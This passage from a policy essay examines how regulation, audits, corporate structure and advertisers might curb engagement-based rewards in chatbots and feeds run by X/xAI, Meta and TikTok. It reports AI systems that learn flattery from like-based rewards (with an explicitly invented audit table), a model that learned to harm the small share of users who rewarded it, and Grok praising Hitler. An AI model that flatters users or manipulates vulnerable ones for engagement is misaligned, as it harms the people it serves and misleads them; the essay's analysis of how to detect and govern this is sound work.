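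The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and focused on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the harm they allege comes from repetition. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to rely more on what people say they want. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), and can still contest them.

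Removing one engagement signal gives the others more influence. X's formula adds 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing, and multiplies the predicted probability of a like by 0.5 and that of a reply usually by 5. Suppose a gloomy video has a predicted viewing time of one minute and a 5% chance of a like, so it scores 0.24 + 0.025 = 0.265. An insult with a predicted viewing time of ten seconds and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24. Without viewing time, the video scores 0.025 and the insult 0.20, so the insult ranks first. A regulator would therefore have to look at the whole formula, or at what people end up seeing.

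Companies' own risk reports often don't measure what their feeds show users. TikTok's 2025 report cites removals of rule-breaking videos as evidence that it has reduced the risk. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that these removals don't measure repeated exposure to videos that the rules allow. TikTok also measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by whether their feeds change.

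Identifying a risk doesn't ensure that a company reduces it. Meta identified scam advertisements as a risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over its first four annual reports, according to preliminary findings in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta also faces a demand to remove addictive features, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

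### Limits on combining data

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Meta, Google and ByteDance need a user's consent to combine personal data from a service such as Instagram with personal data from their other services. The rule applies to them because the European Commission has designated them as gatekeepers, companies that businesses depend on to reach customers. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between consenting to this for advertising and paying for a subscription. Meta later agreed to offer Europeans a choice of less personalised advertisements, so the Act has changed how a network's owner uses data.

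It is less clear that the Act limits training. The Cologne court that refused in 2025 to stop Meta's use of public posts took the view that Meta was not combining data about any individual user. On that reading, a reward model trained on pooled likes from millions of Instagram users might also fall outside the rule, though another court could disagree.

The Digital Markets Act doesn't bind X, because the Commission decided in October 2024 that X was not an important enough gateway for businesses to count as a gatekeeper. In Europe, xAI therefore has to satisfy privacy law when it combines X's data with Grok's, but not the Act's additional rule on combining data.

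### What the AI Act makes developers write down

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It might cover a chatbot that tricks someone out of their savings, but probably not one that flatters a million people into staying for five more minutes, because the harm to each person is small. Roeingh (2026) notes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that legislators didn't write the ban with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

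The Act's rules for general-purpose models deal more directly with the reward signal. Under Annex XI, a developer's technical documentation must cover its training methods and "what the model is designed to optimise for". If xAI rewarded Grok for likes on X, this documentation should mention it. The developer must give it to the Commission on request but doesn't have to publish it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a decision about any model's reward signal.

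Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks to society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this and lists harmful manipulation among the risks. xAI signed the code's safety chapter, while Meta declined to sign any part of the code. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### Rules for companion chatbots

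American states have mostly regulated what companion chatbots do, not how developers train them. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If companies know a user is a child, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual material. An early draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that clause.

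New York went further in a law that its governor signed on 28 October 2026. The law restricts twelve kinds of companion features for people under 18, including flattery, simulated emotions and the use of what a child has confided, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa writes that the law's definition can include general-purpose assistants, and that users get the child's version until the company establishes that they are adults.

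A developer could comply by penalising flattery during post-training. It could instead leave the model unchanged and apply a filter or instructions only for minors. The second option is cheaper and does not change the training incentive for adult users.

State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose warns that the resulting patchwork of laws could make compliance harder without protecting children much, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The patchwork might also strengthen the companies that own social networks, because large companies can afford lawyers for each state more easily than small ones can.

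On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed one set of rules for the whole EU in its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which is not yet law. It would bar networks from recommending content to children solely on the basis of engagement signals. Officials said their TikTok investigation inspired this provision. Because of the word "solely", a formula that gave 95% of its weight to engagement and 5% to surveys might still comply.

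The proposal has a different rule for chatbots that children can use, including general-purpose ones. They must not simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, regulators would enforce this rule through the AI Act's system and the rules for feeds through the Digital Services Act's. A chatbot inside a feed might therefore have two sets of supervisors. Roeingh also asks how a company could test for a dependency that may take months to develop.

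China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid companies from using algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending. The rules cover software that generates content as well as software that ranks it, so they could apply to ByteDance's and Tencent's chatbots. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published more specific draft rules for human-like chatbots. The draft would bar companies from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human contact a design goal, and would require separate consent to train on users' conversations.

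A rule that forbids certain design goals comes close to regulating rewards, but a company can choose a reward that has the forbidden effect without stating the goal. For example, it might reward return visits and call the goal "satisfaction". Regulators would need results from the company's experiments to show that it knew what effect the reward had.

### Would separating the companies help?

The most drastic remedy is to forbid a company from owning both a social network and an AI developer. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, made the best-known modern case for such rules in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). She argued that a dominant platform has a conflict of interest when it competes with businesses that depend on it, and that rules about its conduct are hard to enforce. Her precedents include a 1906 American law that barred railways from carrying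 most goods they produced themselves.

Khan was concerned with fairness to rivals, so her argument applies most directly to an owner that withholds its network's data or promotes its own chatbot in the feed. The effect of separation on training is less certain. In the earlier economic model, an owner whose chatbot brought in advertising income without harming the feed chose an eagerness of 0.75, which separation would reduce to 0.5. An owner whose chatbot also harmed the feed chose 0.375, which separation would raise to 0.5, or to 0.75 if the network then paid the developer for the extra advertising. A separation law might therefore need to restrict such payments too.

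Critics of forced separation expect it to reduce efficiency. Herbert Hovenkamp, a law professor, argued in *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021) that breaking up platforms would often harm their users, and that regulators should first consider less drastic changes, such as requiring platforms to work with rivals' products. In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007), Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade reviewed studies of many industries and found that integration usually benefited consumers as well as companies. One study found that petrol prices rose by nearly three cents a gallon in American states that barred oil refiners from running petrol stations.

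These studies mostly measured prices and output, but a cheap chatbot could still mislead people. Separating X from xAI may also lose fewer efficiencies than separating a refiner from its petrol stations, because Grok used X's posts and reached X's users before the companies merged. But since the companies could work together that closely without a merger, separating them would achieve little if Musk still controlled both, so an effective rule would have to apply to controlling shareholders too.

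ByteDance's sale of most of TikTok's American business shows that a government can force a network's owner to give up control. However, the US government required the sale for national security reasons, and the new company still licenses ByteDance's algorithm.

A milder version keeps one owner but separates the managers. In 2006, under an agreement with the regulator Ofcom, the British telephone company BT moved its local network into a division called Openreach, which had to treat BT's rivals the same as BT. Ten years later Ofcom concluded that Openreach still had an incentive to favour BT, and pressed for it to become a separate company within the group, with its own board. Separate managers at X and xAI would probably have a similar incentive to favour each other's business if the same person decided their budgets.

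Requiring SpaceX to publish separate accounts for X and xAI would make the financial incentive easier to see, but it wouldn't stop xAI from pursuing advertising income for X. SpaceX reports the two as parts of one segment, so outsiders can't see what either would owe the other for data, computing or promotion. With those figures, investors and regulators could at least estimate how much advertising income Grok brings to X.

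### Keeping engagement records out of training

A company could keep its network's likes, clicks and viewing times out of the reward models for its chatbot. It would store these records where the training team couldn't open them, log every request for access, and list the data used to train each reward model. Meta's character team voluntarily adopted part of this restriction when it decided not to use people's reactions as a direct reward.

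Internal barriers to using data can fail. Amazon had a policy against using individual sellers' data to develop its own products, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that employees had done so. Amazon said this would have broken its rules and opened an investigation. An AI developer's staff might face the same temptation if they had an engagement target to meet and easy access to the social network's records.

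Engagement can also influence a model without entering its reward. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a chatbot on testers' choices alone, then releases whichever keeps people talking longest. If the versions' effects on conversation time typically differ from the average by 1%, the best of the 20 will be about 1.9% above average. If the developer starts each round from the previous winner, ten rounds would lengthen conversations by about 20%, even though the developer never trained a reward model on engagement records. A useful barrier would therefore also have to cover the tests used to choose which version to release.

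Publishing what a model is rewarded for would help outsiders spot such a problem. A developer could list each reward, its weight, the source of the judgements and the measures it used to choose the final version. The reward weights alone aren't enough, because a bias can lie in what a model has learned, as Leibniz-HBI pointed out about X's feed. Likewise, a chatbot's reward for "helpfulness" could be based on ratings from testers who were told to prefer the more engaging reply.

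A developer could replace some click data with surveys that ask people, a week after a conversation, whether the advice was useful. If 0.1% of the 117 million monthly users of Grok's features answered once a month, xAI would get 117,000 answers a month. Collecting a million, the number of examples in Meta's hearts experiment, would take eight to nine months, which is slow but feasible. Training on the answers would favour advice that people were glad to have followed, although someone the chatbot had misled about a medicine might still be satisfied.

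### How an auditor could test an engagement reward

An auditor can isolate the effect of an engagement reward by training two versions of a model identically, except that version B also gets a reward based on likes. People then judge both versions' answers to the same questions without knowing which version wrote each one. These numbers are invented:

| Test, with 1,000 questions each | Version A | Version B | Questions on which they differ | Change in percentage points |
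| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses a harmful request | 94.0% | 92.0% | 40 | −2.0 ± 1.2 |
| Refuses a harmless request | 8.0% | 7.0% | 40 | −1.0 ± 1.2 |
| Answers a factual question correctly | 85.0% | 84.5% | 75 | −0.5 ± 1.7 |
| Agrees with a user's mistake | 12.0% | 18.0% | 100 | +6.0 ± 2.0 |

Both versions answer the same questions, so only the questions on which they differ affect the comparison. The 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 times the square root of the number of those questions, divided by 1,000. For harmful requests, where the versions differ on 40 questions, that gives 1.96 × √40 / 1,000, or about 1.2 percentage points.

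In this example, the reward for likes made the model more flattering and slightly more willing to help with harmful requests. It had no clear effect on accuracy or needless refusals, so an audit that tested only accuracy would have missed the damage. The margins of error don't account for random differences between training runs, which can produce somewhat different models even when the rewards are identical, so the auditor should train several pairs of models. If flattery rises by 5 to 7 points in every pair, the reward is the likely cause, but if it rises by 6 in one pair and falls by 4 in the next, the first result may have been chance.

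The auditor should also give the models descriptions of different users. In the earlier therapy experiment, a model learned to harm only the 2% of users who rewarded it. A sample of 1,000 profiles matched to the population would include only about 20 such users, so the auditor should test a much larger share of vulnerable users. The auditor should also run long conversations, since some habits may not appear in a first reply.

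This audit needs the developer's cooperation because outsiders can't create version A and therefore can't tell which reward caused a chatbot's flattery. They can measure how much a released chatbot flatters people. A Commission official similarly said that testing TikTok's feed "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Retraining a frontier model several times would be expensive, but the auditor could compare only the last stage of post-training or use a smaller model. Developers may already have suitable results, as Meta did from its hearts experiment, and a regulator could ask for those first.

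Comparing the versions on real users would be more realistic but could harm them. Martin, citing a Bloomberg report on an internal review, writes that when TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, it withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The report doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him. Even so, an auditor should use test questions and informed volunteers wherever those are enough.

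### Who can stop a release?

An audit only helps if the managers responsible for growth can't ignore it. A company could give a safety officer the power to delay a release, pay that officer a salary that doesn't depend on usage, and let only the board overrule a delay. An officer with this power might have held back OpenAI's April 2025 update, but only if the expert testers' unease had been enough reason to delay it.

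Banks provide some evidence that independent risk officers help. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, 2013) compared large American banks and found that those with stronger, more independent risk management before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Cautious banks may have been more likely to appoint strong risk officers, so the study doesn't prove that the officers caused the difference. Banks can also measure losses on loans more easily than a developer can measure the harm from flattery.

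A board is a weak check on a controlling shareholder who can replace its members. SpaceX told investors that it would be a "controlled company" because Musk would hold most of the votes, and that it intended to use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. Nasdaq allows a controlled company to operate without a majority of independent directors. A safety officer at xAI would therefore have little protection if Musk wanted a release to go ahead. Requiring the company to publish any decision to overrule the officer would at least make such decisions more damaging to its reputation.

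### Have advertisers, app stores or investors changed anything?

Many advertisers left Twitter after Musk bought it in October 2022, and in July 2023 he said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. In November 2023, after more companies left over an antisemitic post he had endorsed, he swore at them from a conference stage and told them not to advertise. X sued an advertisers' association and several of its members in August 2024, and the association closed its brand-safety programme within days.

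X changed how it places advertisements to keep them away from material that might embarrass a brand. This protects advertisers and restores some of X's income without requiring X to remove the material or train Grok differently. X's advertising revenue grew again in 2025, the year Grok praised Hitler, so the advertiser boycott doesn't seem to have given xAI enough reason to prevent that praise.

Advertisers also have less influence now, since they supplied only 7% of the AI segment's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At the full rate, Anthropic's payments for computing would equal about half of that quarter's revenue, so it could put more pressure on xAI than all of X's advertisers together. There is no public sign that Anthropic has used its position to influence how xAI trains Grok.

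App stores can force faster changes. Apple removed the social network Tumblr from its store in November 2018 over child sexual abuse material, and Tumblr announced a ban on adult content within weeks. Apple also removed Parler in January 2021 and let it return that spring with stricter moderation. But Parler hid some hateful posts in its iPhone app and left them visible elsewhere. A company under such pressure may change only one version of its product.

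In January 2026, three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Both apps remained available, and Grok rose in Apple's ranking, though Apple and Google could have pressed xAI in private. X restricted image editing that same month, but governments were also threatening it, so it's hard to tell what part, if any, the stores played in the decision.

SpaceX's securities filing gave investors plenty of warning about Grok, with one of the most comprehensive lists of regulatory risks from any large AI platform, according to Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so a long list doesn't commit SpaceX to reducing them. The other shareholders can't outvote Musk, but they can sell their shares, and a lower share price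 would make it more expensive for SpaceX to raise money for data centres. Investors may have welcomed the company's move from image generation to coding in November 2026, but the reports of the layoffs, which mention the new priorities, don't mention any demand from shareholders.
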